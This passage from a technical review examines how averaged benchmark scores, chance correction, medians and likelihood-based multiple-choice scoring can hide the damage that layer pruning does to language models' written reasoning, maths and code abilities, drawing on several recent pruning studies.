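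A program that guessed on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and scored zero on the other three would have an average retention of 23%. ShortGPT's reported average is 32.0%, which falls to 16.8% after correcting for chance. The same correction only lowers LaCo's average at 4 layers from 81.7% to 80.6%, because its multiple-choice scores had barely fallen. Chance correction reveals damage on multiple-choice tasks, but high scores on those tasks can still dilute a collapse on the others.

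Some benchmarks mix questions with different numbers of options. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, corrects for guessing on each question separately. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1/(n − 1) points, where n is the number of options. With four options, a guesser gains 1 point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time, for an average of zero.

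Correcting for chance also changes how large the gap between multiple-choice and written tasks appears. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, reviewed 20 studies of damaged models and could recompute 13 published rankings of which tasks fail first. In nine of these, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format.

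One of the nine comes from *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), which removed about a quarter of the layers from several models, briefly retrained the models, and reported separate averages for seven multiple-choice tasks and four generative ones. Wang and Bagci calculate that correction roughly halves the gap between the two groups, from 0.27–0.40 to 0.06–0.25.

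For example, a Qwen2.5-7B model in the same study scored 0.200 on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, after pruning and retraining. That is worse than the 0.25 expected from guessing, but it counts as 48.8% retention because the original model scored only about 0.41. The model's average retention across all seven multiple-choice tasks was 70.6%, which falls to about 40% when each task is corrected for chance. That is still far above its 16.2% average on the generated tasks.

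In another recomputed case, the ranking reversed. Wang and Bagci note that ShortGPT's 7B models seemed to fail first at summarization, a generated task. But in the 13B models, summarization lost 25–39% of its score, while BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, lost 55–61% of its margin over guessing. So part of the apparent resilience of multiple-choice tasks comes from the scoring, and how much varies by study.

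### When the original score is very low

In Luo and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-13B scored 10.2% on HumanEval before any layers were skipped, barely above the 10% level at which Goel and colleagues distrust retention. With a baseline this low, solving one more or one fewer of the 164 problems changes retention by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 for Llama-3-8B.

If a model solves a share p of n problems, the typical chance variation in its score, as a fraction of the score itself, is

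√((1 − p) / (p × n))

This comes to 23% for Llama-2-13B on HumanEval and 12% for Llama-3-8B. On GSM8K, with about 1,300 test problems and an original score of 0.679, it is 2%. These figures describe how much the score would vary across fresh sets of equally hard problems, not how much a model's score would vary on the same problems. Still, FlexiDepth's 94% retention on HumanEval with Llama-2-13B is very weak evidence about whether skipping did any harm.

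Chance correction can make this worse because it shrinks the denominator. Wang and Bagci therefore include a task only if the original model scores at least 40% of the way from chance to perfect. This requires a score of at least 0.55 on tasks with four options, 0.70 with two options, and 0.40 when guessing earns nothing.

A cut-off this strict would exclude HumanEval, on which Llama-3-8B scores 0.299, and so remove the only task on which LaCo collapsed at 4 layers. The fall from 49 solved problems to 5 is far too large to be chance, even though the retention percentage is imprecise. For a low-scoring task, the two counts are more informative than the percentage.

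### Gains that cancel losses

*Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies the theory of voting to benchmarks, repeats the common criticism that a few outlying tasks can dominate the mean. This is compatible with the dilution rule, under which the mean responds too weakly to a failed task, because retention cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. A collapse can take at most 1/K off the average, while a large gain on a very low original score can add much more. If a model goes from 2% to 8% on one task, its retention on that task is 400%. In a suite of six tasks, that adds 50 points to the average, enough to cancel three complete collapses.

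FlexiDepth's 100.7% average with 8 layers skipped is a milder case. The average over the other five tasks, without HumanEval, is 98.0%, so the seven extra Python problems the model solved on HumanEval turned a small loss into a small gain.

Developers could exploit this. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* works out the fewest datasets a developer must train on to lift a model to the top of a leaderboard that ranks by the mean. The developer sorts the datasets by how much the model could gain from training on each one, then trains on those with the largest gains until their sum covers the deficit, so the model can still score poorly on the rest. Gains and losses can also cancel out among the questions of a single benchmark, where even a table of per-task scores won't show them.

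### Weighting by task or by question

Average retention gives every benchmark the same weight, however many questions it contains. The alternative is to pool all the questions. In the LaCo example, five of the six tasks score each answer as right or wrong (the sixth, CoQA, gives partial credit for word overlap). MMLU has about 14,000 test questions and HellaSwag about 10,000, compared with 164 for HumanEval. Across all the questions in those five tasks, LaCo kept about 98% of the original model's correct answers. HumanEval has 0.6% of the questions, so a total failure on it would lower the pooled result by less than a third of a percentage point.

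Equal weight per task at least keeps larger tasks from dominating the average. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for image models, gives each dataset within a task the same weight regardless of its size, then ranks the models and averages their ranks. It acknowledges that such rankings lose nuance when read on their own.

Even with equal weights, an average depends on what counts as a separate task. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* merges the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams into one component, so AIME counts once. Pruning suites often list ARC-easy and ARC-challenge as two tasks, though they are two halves of one collection of science questions. That gives multiple-choice science twice the weight of any other subject.

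### Suites with no written reasoning

An average cannot reflect the loss of an ability that none of its tasks measure. In *SkipGPT*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that chooses for each token whether to skip the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer. They tested it on seven multiple-choice benchmarks and measured perplexity on two collections of text. The appendices add perplexity at more levels of skipping and further examples of layer similarity, but no maths, code or other tasks that require a written solution.

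Zhao and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B retained over 80% of its performance with 40% of its parameters skipped per token, before any retraining of the model's own weights. The seven-task average fell from 72.7 to 59.8, while average perplexity rose from 8.4 to 59.7. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so the model went from choosing among about 8 options to choosing among about 60.

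Measured from the chance floor, the shortened model's seven-task retention is about 61%, rather than 82%. Even this figure overstates its performance on BoolQ, where it scored 60.4. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored slightly higher. After fine-tuning, the average recovered to 70.3 and perplexity to 10.4. This is a strong recovery, but these measures don't show whether the model can still work through a maths problem in writing.

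The tests in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) have a similar gap. The method removes the layers that contribute least, judging contribution by how much perplexity changes across many combinations of layers, because one layer's importance depends on which others remain. The main suite has eight multiple-choice tasks plus LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The paper also reports perplexity on three collections of text and accuracy on ANLI, a three-option test of whether one statement follows from another. The appendices give per-task scores for larger models, retraining results and many ablations, all with the same kinds of measure.

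With 12 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers removed by the paper's method, the model averaged 0.395 over the nine tasks, which is 64% of the original model's 0.619. But random guessing would average about 0.278 on these tasks, and the pruned model kept only 34% of the original's margin over guessing. Its MMLU score of 0.237 was below chance but still counted as 57% retention. The largest drop was on LAMBADA, from 0.739 to 0.173, and this is the only task where guessing scores close to zero. On ANLI, the method's best results were 36.7% and 36.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

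Zhao and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both test 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, which have more maths ability to lose than the Llama-2 models they also include. Llama-2 models would have made poor subjects for a maths test, since Wei and colleagues measured only 0.21 on GSM8K for Llama2-7B at full depth. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should test compressed models on what they can produce, not only on what they can recognize.

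Including generated tasks is not enough if their scores are then averaged together. Among the pruned and retrained models in Shrestha and colleagues' study, one Gemma model and one Llama model have exactly the same average retention over four generated tasks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of the Python benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, and XSUM tests one-sentence summaries of news articles.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Average |
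|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.7% | 10.3% | 21.2% | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5% | 43.4% | 30.2% | 7.7% | 30.4% |

The Gemma model can still summarize but has lost nearly all its maths ability, while the Llama model has kept some of its maths and coding ability but can hardly summarize. Users would easily notice this difference, but the average score doesn't show it.

### The normalized median

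Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) avoid two of the problems above in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They skipped, reordered and repeated the middle layers of Llama2-7B without retraining, and tested the model on ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K, WinoGrande and LAMBADA. They rescaled each benchmark so that 0 is the score from guessing and 1 is the full model's score, then took the median across benchmarks. Where some answers are more common than others, they set the zero point at the score for always giving the most common answer, which would deal with the BoolQ problem. The median also keeps one extreme result on a low-scoring task from distorting the summary.

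But a median can hide failures completely. With five benchmarks, it is the third-best result, so two can fall to zero without changing it as long as the other three hold up. LaCo's normalized median across six tasks is 94% at 4 layers. It would still be 94% if both GSM8K and HumanEval fell to zero, because it depends only on the third- and fourth-best results.

Sun and colleagues plot each benchmark separately. They describe the decline from skipping layers as graceful for many of the benchmarks, and report that ARC and GSM8K fell most steeply under most of their changes. When they ran the middle layers in parallel, the decline was graceful on everything except GSM8K. But their final chart, which compares all the variants for Llama2-7B, shows only the median. A reader who chose a variant by its rank in that chart could pick one that ruins the model's arithmetic.

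### What averages do well

Averages are still useful for comparing many models at once. Ding and colleagues' main table has 180 scores, covering five pruning methods at four model sizes on nine tasks, and few readers could rank the methods from those alone. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* got nearly the same ranking by energy use whether it combined the components with a plain sum or a geometric mean (a correlation of at least 0.985, where 1 means identical), and dropping any one component made just as little difference. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) averages both accuracies and ranks, and EngGPT2 comes out well ahead of the other Italian models under both methods. Different summaries agree when scores on the tasks mostly rise and fall together, but LaCo and MindSkip swapped places because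 their losses fell on different tasks.

Averaging also reduces noise. If each of K scores has an independent chance error of typical size σ, their mean has a typical error of σ/√K. When a compression method lowers every score by L, the average also falls by L, so the loss is √K times easier to detect in the average than in any single score. When it lowers only one score by L, the average falls by L/K, and the loss is √K times harder to detect in the average than in that task's own score. With ten tasks, the factor is about 3.2 in both cases. The average is therefore well suited to detecting slight damage across all tasks, but not a collapse on one.

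Finally, an average can be exactly the right number for someone who knows what the model will be used for. If w_i is the share of requests that resemble task i, the share of the original model's successes that remains is

(sum of w_i × new score_i) / (sum of w_i × original score_i)

Suppose 80% of requests are maths problems like those in GSM8K and 20% are Python tasks like those in HumanEval. LaCo at 4 layers then keeps 78% of the original model's successes and MindSkip keeps 56%. With the shares reversed, LaCo keeps 38% and MindSkip 60%.

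## Why multiple-choice accuracy outlasts written answers

MMLU mostly tests knowledge and GSM8K calculation, and evaluators also score them differently. Either difference could explain why a compressed model keeps one score and loses the other. Scoring the two differently is still standard. For Gemma 4 models with thinking mode off, *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) scores five multiple-choice benchmarks by likelihood and GSM8K by a written chain of thought.

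The gap between multiple-choice and written-answer performance can be very large. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed either the attention or the feed-forward part of eight layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without retraining it.

| Benchmark | Answer | Original | 8 attention parts removed | 8 feed-forward parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
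| MMLU | Listed options | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| WinoGrande | Listed options | 78.8 | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| GSM8K | Written reasoning | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | A few written words | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | A few written words | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

The last two rows show that short answers are at risk as well as long reasoning. These answers require hardly any chain of reasoning, yet the model without the eight feed-forward parts could barely produce them.

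Multiple-choice scores can even rank compressed models misleadingly. *ShortOPD* (2026) reports on two models, pruned from 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger averaged 69.41 on multiple choice, compared with 51.14 for the smaller, but scored slightly lower on generated tasks (16.17 versus 17.23).

### Why likelihood scoring is forgiving

Suppose the answer choices for a question about the capital of Australia are Canberra, Perth, Hobart and Darwin. The probabilities below are invented, and each city name counts as one token.

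| Next token | Original model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Perth | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Hobart | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Darwin | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| All other tokens together | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Canberra has lost two-thirds of its probability, but it is still four times as likely as Perth, so the evaluation program marks the compressed model correct. If the same model has to write the answer, its most likely output is "Sydney". The multiple-choice test doesn't detect this error because Sydney isn't an option.

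The reason lies in how a model turns scores into probabilities. The output head gives each token i a raw score z_i, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The ratio between two options is therefore exp(z_a − z_b), which depends on their two logits and nothing else. If compression changes each logit by Δ_i, the correct option c still beats a rival j as long as

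Δ_j − Δ_c < z_c − z_j

A rival overtakes the correct option only if its score, relative to the correct option's, rises by more than the original gap between them. A four-option question has three such rivals. When the model writes its own answer, every other token in the vocabulary is a rival, and Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. A change that lowers the scores of all four options equally doesn't affect multiple-choice accuracy, but it can let other tokens overtake them in a written answer.

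When a model writes a solution, it also takes each token it produces as input, so a wrong token can affect everything after it. Under likelihood scoring, the original and compressed models read the same text, and the test ends after one comparison. If a written solution had 100 tokens that all had to be right, and the model got each one right 99% of the time, it would complete only about 37% of solutions without a mistake. Real solutions don't need every token to be exactly right, since a model can phrase a step in several ways and sometimes corrects itself, but a small error rate per token still lowers accuracy far more in a long answer than in a single choice.

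*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared likelihood scoring with generated answers on the same multiple-choice benchmarks and found that likelihood scoring consistently gave much lower scores. A model can therefore start with a lower score under likelihood scoring and still lose less of it after compression.

### The first token and the ones after it

He et al. looked for this pattern inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after removing attention from eight layers. They gave the original and pruned models the same prompt and compared their outputs token by token. The outputs were most alike at the first generated token and diverged sharply afterwards, as the two models began to process different text.

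They also derived an approximation for how far compression moves the whole probability distribution, from p to q:

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var_p(Δz) / (2T²)

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and T is the sampling temperature, normally 1. The variance weights each token by its original probability, so changes to the logits of likely tokens matter most. If every logit shifts by the same amount, the variance is zero and the distribution stays the same. On multiple-choice prompts, the letters A to D were usually not among the model's most likely next tokens. They were in the tail of the distribution, where the shifts were milder, and they often kept their order, with the same letter ranked first. He and colleagues list only four such prompts, which illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs.

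They put much of the blame on softmax, which they say amplifies small changes in the logits into large changes in probability. This can matter when a model samples tokens at random. But softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so it can't affect greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most likely token. There, the larger number of competing tokens and the feedback from earlier tokens are better explanations.

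### The same questions with and without options

MMLU and GSM8K differ in their questions as well as their scoring. In their June 2026 paper *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen and colleagues kept the questions fixed. They used WANDA, a weight-pruning method, to set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero, then tested it on TyDiQA, a set of questions about short passages. They chose 200 questions in each of nine languages because the same pruning hurts some languages much more than others. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

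The model answered each question in three formats, always with the passage in the prompt:

- It wrote a short answer without seeing any options.
- It saw the correct answer and three wrong ones, then wrote its answer.
- It wrote nothing, and the program picked the option with the highest likelihood.

Wen and colleagues then took the questions that the original model had got right both by likelihood and in writing without options. The pruned model still got some of these right by likelihood but could no longer answer them in writing. The share of such questions, called the dissociation rate, was 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

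Lucky guesses can't explain most of the gap between multiple-choice and written accuracy. If pruning had erased the answers and the model were guessing among four options, it would have failed three questions in both formats for every one it guessed correctly. But it failed few questions in both formats.

The pruned model often came close to writing the right answer. On questions it could now get right only when scored by likelihood, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among its predictions. On questions the original model had already failed, the median rank was 17. Greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token, so the model misses the answer even if the correct token drops only to third or fourth.

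The results from sampling are similar. On a subset of 100 questions per language, pruning cut greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a correct answer among ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The 56.3% is an upper limit on what sampling could recover, because a user wouldn't know which of the ten answers to trust.

The effect also appeared in other set-ups. The dissociation rate was 28.1% for Qwen3-8B across all languages, 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. On XQuAD, a second multilingual dataset, it was 31.9% for Qwen3-8B. Calibrating the pruning on text in several languages instead of only English improved both written and multiple-choice accuracy but barely changed the gap between them.

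In the Qwen3 family, pruning clearly hurt written answers more than multiple-choice accuracy only in the 8B and 14B models. In the smaller versions, it hurt multiple-choice accuracy at least as much. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that larger models may store the relevant information more redundantly. Phi-3-mini, which is smaller than Qwen3-8B, doesn't fit a simple rule about size.

Some of the answers marked wrong may be acceptable. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the question was "When were the Azores discovered?" The original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which is less precise but consistent with the expected answer. The scoring program marked the second answer wrong because it did not contain the expected words. Adding one worked example of the expected style to the prompt shrank the accuracy loss from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and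 from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. At least part of the loss was therefore easy to repair, and some of it may have been a change of style.

The multiple-choice version may also have been too easy. The wrong options were correct answers to other questions in the same language, so the right option may often have been the only one that appeared in the passage. Wen and colleagues also tested wrong options spelled like the right answer, which were meant to be harder, and the dissociation rate barely changed (26.5%, compared with 27.2%). But these options also came from other questions, so a model could still have found the answer by checking which option appeared in the passage.

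### Where in the model the choice appears

Multiple-choice scores may also survive layer removal because the model settles on an option well before its last layer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, a May 2026 paper, measured this with a decision margin. They took each token's vector after layer l, applied the model's final normalization and output head, and read off the logits of the options as if the model had stopped there. Over N questions, the margin is

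DM(l) = (1/N) Σ (z_c − highest z among the wrong options)

It is positive when the correct option leads on average and negative when a wrong one does.

The margin stayed negative through the early layers, then rose sharply above zero at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this crossing the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase. In the first layers of Llama3-8B, one option letter dominated regardless of the question. From about layer 13 the predictions spread across the options, and the correct option took the lead around layer 18.

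On this account, a Llama model can lose many late layers and still choose correctly because earlier layers have already formed the choice. Qwen3-4B has fewer layers after its crossing, and it did collapse at a lower level of pruning. Across combinations of models and tasks, the crossing layer had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of layers that could be pruned before collapse. That correlation is based on only three models and a few tasks.

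Removing particular layers from Llama3-8B gives a more direct test. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Layer 16 removed | Layer 17 removed | Layer 18 removed | Layer 19 removed | Layers 17 and 18 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 82.76 | 72.27 | 81.66 | 82.68 | 55.03 |
| HellaSwag | 68.48 | 47.39 | 65.04 | 71.92 | 37.62 |
| MMLU | 64.40 | 56.98 | 61.41 | 64.71 | 41.42 |
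| PIQA | 80.30 | 80.58 | 80.90 | 79.92 | 77.09 |
| BoolQ | 77.89 | 81.22 | 78.62 | 80.95 | 77.98 |

Layer 17 clearly matters for the first three benchmarks. But layer 16 also belongs to the Silent Phase, and removing it did little more harm than removing layer 19. Scores on PIQA and BoolQ hardly changed in any of these cases. The evidence better supports a critical layer for some tasks than two phases that divide the whole model.

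A model with no idea of the answer would have a negative margin rather than zero, because the correct option has to beat the best of its rivals. A negative margin at an earlier layer may also mean that the information is present in a form the output head can't yet decode, since the head is built for the last layer.

Shi and colleagues studied only multiple choice, because it has fixed options and a clear correct answer, and left written answers to future work. In Elhoushi and colleagues' coding example, Llama 7B needed about 23 layers per token. This suggests that writing may depend on somewhat later layers than choosing an option does, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

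### How the test changes which layers seem to matter

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They scored the models on MMLU by comparing the likelihood of the answer options, by measuring the likelihood of the answer as a continuation of the text, and by having the models generate an answer. Under both kinds of likelihood scoring, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the models generated their answers, removing middle and later layers also caused substantial losses.

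The questions were the same throughout, so their subject can't explain the difference. The scoring could explain it, although Song and colleagues don't separate wrong choices from answers that the grading program failed to extract. Failed extraction can be a serious problem even for an undamaged model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* found that a strict answer format lowered GSM8K scores by 30.5 points compared with a more lenient one.

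Song and colleagues also changed the task while keeping likelihood scoring. On HellaSwag, removing an early layer from Llama-3.1-8B cut accuracy by up to 0.3, while removing a middle or later one made almost no difference. Looking up a value in a list of key-value pairs depended even more on the first few layers, with losses of up to 0.8. On MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, the largest loss was only about 0.06, but removing middle layers also lowered accuracy. Calculation therefore seems to use more of the model's layers even when the model writes nothing.

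Written maths was far more sensitive. On GSM8K, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy by more than 0.5 in the worst cases, whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. Within layer 35, disabling any one of a few attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) reduced accuracy by about 0.6, while disabling one of the others usually had little effect.

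The important layers were sometimes early or middle ones. Performance on GSM8K depended most on these layers in Llama-3.1-8B and in a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Even on Song and colleagues' own evidence, it is too simple to say that knowledge sits in shallow layers and reasoning in deep ones.

### An early test of the two explanations

In an older paper, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of answer length from that of difficulty. They removed a continuous block of layers whose input and output vectors pointed in similar directions, then usually retrained the model briefly on web text. MMLU scores for Llama-2 models stayed almost flat until about half the layers were gone, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The retrained models' ability to predict the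 next token of ordinary text worsened gradually as more layers were removed.

Gromov and colleagues asked whether a model needs its deeper layers for complex computation such as reasoning, or whenever it has to generate many tokens before it answers. To compare these possibilities, they tested Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, HellaSwag and a version of MMLU in which the model writes a chain of thought before choosing an option.

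When Gromov and colleagues removed layers, GSM8K scores fell immediately, which either the difficulty of the task or the length of the output could explain. HellaSwag scores also fell immediately, although the model writes nothing in that test. MMLU scores with a chain of thought stayed flat through a long stretch of removals, much like ordinary MMLU scores. The researchers took this as initial evidence that difficulty matters more than output length.

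The HellaSwag result shows that likelihood scoring doesn't protect every task. Similarly, in Luo and colleagues' table, LayerSkip with 8 layers skipped kept 97% of its MMLU score but only 74% of its HellaSwag score. The reason may be that a HellaSwag score adds up the model's predictions for every token of an ending, while an MMLU score usually depends on one letter. Worse next-token prediction would then directly lower the HellaSwag score. This explanation doesn't require HellaSwag to involve deeper reasoning than MMLU.

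The flat MMLU curve is weaker evidence of intact reasoning than it seems. Before any pruning, Llama-2-70B scored about 69% on ordinary MMLU and about 43% with a chain of thought, so writing out its reasoning removed more than half its margin over guessing. A chain that makes the answers worse probably isn't needed, and damage to it may not matter much. The curve shows that a pruned model can write many tokens and still reach the same choice, but not that a chain survives when the answer depends on it.

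Song and colleagues found that generated MMLU answers were fragile, which seems to suggest the opposite. But they tested much smaller models and did no retraining after removing layers.

### How much comes from format and how much from difficulty

For short answers, Wen and colleagues measured the loss in each of three formats as a share of the accuracy that the model could have lost in that format. The average loss was 0.21 for written answers without options, 0.10 for written answers with options in the prompt, and 0.05 for likelihood scoring. Showing the model the options therefore removes roughly two-thirds of the gap between 0.21 and 0.05, and no longer requiring it to write removes the remaining third. The options help because one of them is correct. In a separate check, a list of only wrong options lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 42.2%, while a list that included the right answer raised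 it to 75.8%.

These proportions apply to answers of a few words that the model can find in a passage. They can't explain a fall to zero in maths, because compression also damages the model's ability to calculate. Shrestha and colleagues removed 7 of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave it sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only whether the correct digit was its most likely next token. Accuracy fell from 96% to 37%, even though the model had to produce just one token and none of its own output was fed back into it.

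Errors on hard calculations compound when a written answer needs several of them. If a word problem needed three calculations like these, and each succeeded independently, the original model would get all three right 88% of the time and the pruned model 5% of the time. A multiple-choice question about a fact requires only one choice from a short list, so it avoids both the hard calculation and the repeated chances to fail.

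The evidence suggests that the scoring format accounts for much of the gap when a model has to state something it can still pick from a list. In maths, lost computation does serious damage even before the format matters, and having to write several dependent steps compounds it. None of these experiments shows how much each cause contributes on GSM8K. A multiple-choice version scored by likelihood wouldn't settle this, because the model couldn't write out its working and even the original model would fail many of the problems.

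## How removing layers damages a chain of reasoning

If a written solution needs n steps and each one succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability

P = p^n

The table shows what happens when accuracy per step falls from 99% to 95%. The last row is retention, which is the second row divided by the first.

| Accuracy per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
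| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Retention | 96% | 66% | 1.6% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves the formula for the chain length at which the chance of success falls to 50%. That length is ln(0.5) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy of each step. It is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 14 steps at 95%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that p is the same at every step, and that the model never corrects a mistake. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) also states the condition that the final answer is right only if every step is right. Independence is the least important of these assumptions. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) replaces p^n with the product of the probabilities that each step succeeds given that the earlier ones did.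 That product also shrinks as the chain grows, unless the later steps become almost certain to succeed.

### How real chains depart from the formula

Real chains can do worse than p^n because accuracy per step can fall as the chain gets longer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

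The growing length of the text caused part of the decline. But when the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and more so as the share of wrong totals rose. They counted an addition as correct if it followed from the previous total, even a wrong one, so the drop isn't just an old error carried forward. Larger models had the same weakness.

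When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier total was wrong. Those errors were in previous answers, so the result doesn't show that the models can recover from a mistake in the reasoning they are still writing.

Chains can also do better than p^n, because models sometimes correct themselves. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined successful solutions by a small DeepSeek reasoning model and estimated the chance of reaching the right answer before and after each self-correction. Most corrections changed the chance very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

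Finally, n should not count every token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that roughly 5% to 10% of tokens involve important decisions and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. The paper bases this on other researchers' results and doesn't measure the quantities together on one benchmark. If it is right, a 1,000-token solution might contain only a few dozen places where an error would make the answer wrong. The formula explains why long solutions are fragile, but it can't predict a benchmark score from an error rate per token.

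### Removing one layer at a time

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They tested each shortened model on maths (GSM8K), code (HumanEval+) and summarization (XSUM).

Removing some layers made little difference, including early ones in Qwen and some later ones in Llama. Removing others sharply lowered scores on GSM8K or HumanEval+, and the location of these layers depended on the model and the task. XSUM scores mostly held steady, except where removing a layer damaged the model's text in general.

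In an earlier paper, *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, the same group (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the drops by setting all the weights of one layer to zero at a time, which amounts to skipping it. The critical layers for maths were layer 23 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing them cut accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%.

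The same layers were critical in the base models, the instruction-tuned models, and the models trained on a stronger model's reasoning or by reinforcement learning. They also stayed critical at every difficulty level of MATH-500. This suggests that the pattern forms during pretraining and that later training does not change it.

To investigate what these layers do, Nepal and colleagues clustered the token vectors after each layer and compared the clusters with those after the first layer. On maths text, the clusters changed most around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, which is where the critical layers are. On trivia questions, the clusters hardly changed. They conjecture that the critical layers combine different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators, as maths problems require. They used one long prompt per task and call the analysis exploratory.

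The effects of removing single layers don't simply add up when several are removed, and Shrestha and colleagues present single-layer results as a way to find possible failures, not to predict the effect of larger cuts. On the summarization benchmark XSUM, Llama handled most single-layer removals well. But after reverse-order pruning removed two layers, the model kept only 4% of its XSUM score, even with retraining, while keeping 87% of its GSM8K score. When Block Influence chose the two layers, the model kept 98% of its XSUM score and 93% of its GSM8K score.

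### Arithmetic at the first token

A shortened model may score low on GSM8K because it calculates badly or because it goes wrong partway through a long answer. To distinguish between these causes, Shrestha and colleagues used their test with problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, in which the model's first token has to be the answer, so neither a loop nor an earlier mistake can interfere. They measured accuracy and the change in the correct digit's probability on 200 such problems.

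Removing single layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both measures. The drops also lined up with the drops on GSM8K.

Larger cuts did more harm. Across three model families, removing about a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%. Guessing among the ten digits would score 10%.

For Qwen with seven layers removed, Shrestha and colleagues compared the first-token test with free-form answers to the same problems.

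| Test | Original | Seven layers removed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 96% | 37% | 39% |
| Free-form answer | 80% | 22% | 28% |

Generating the answer made matters worse, but most of the loss was already there at the first token.

Accuracy was even lower in the free-form version than in the first-token test, although the free-form version gave the model room to calculate 7 + 5 first and then subtract 6. This is some evidence against the concern that the first-token test exaggerates the damage to ordinary solutions because it requires both operations at once.

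### Wrong sums and wrong plans

One pruned model planned its solution to a GSM8K problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. In the problem, Gary buys 4 chickens and later has 8 times as many, each of which lays 6 eggs a day. The task is to find how many eggs they lay in a week. The model correctly calculated 4 × 8 = 32, but then wrote 32 × 6 = 364 instead of 192, and 364 × 7 = 2,448 instead of 2,548. The correct total is 1,344 eggs.

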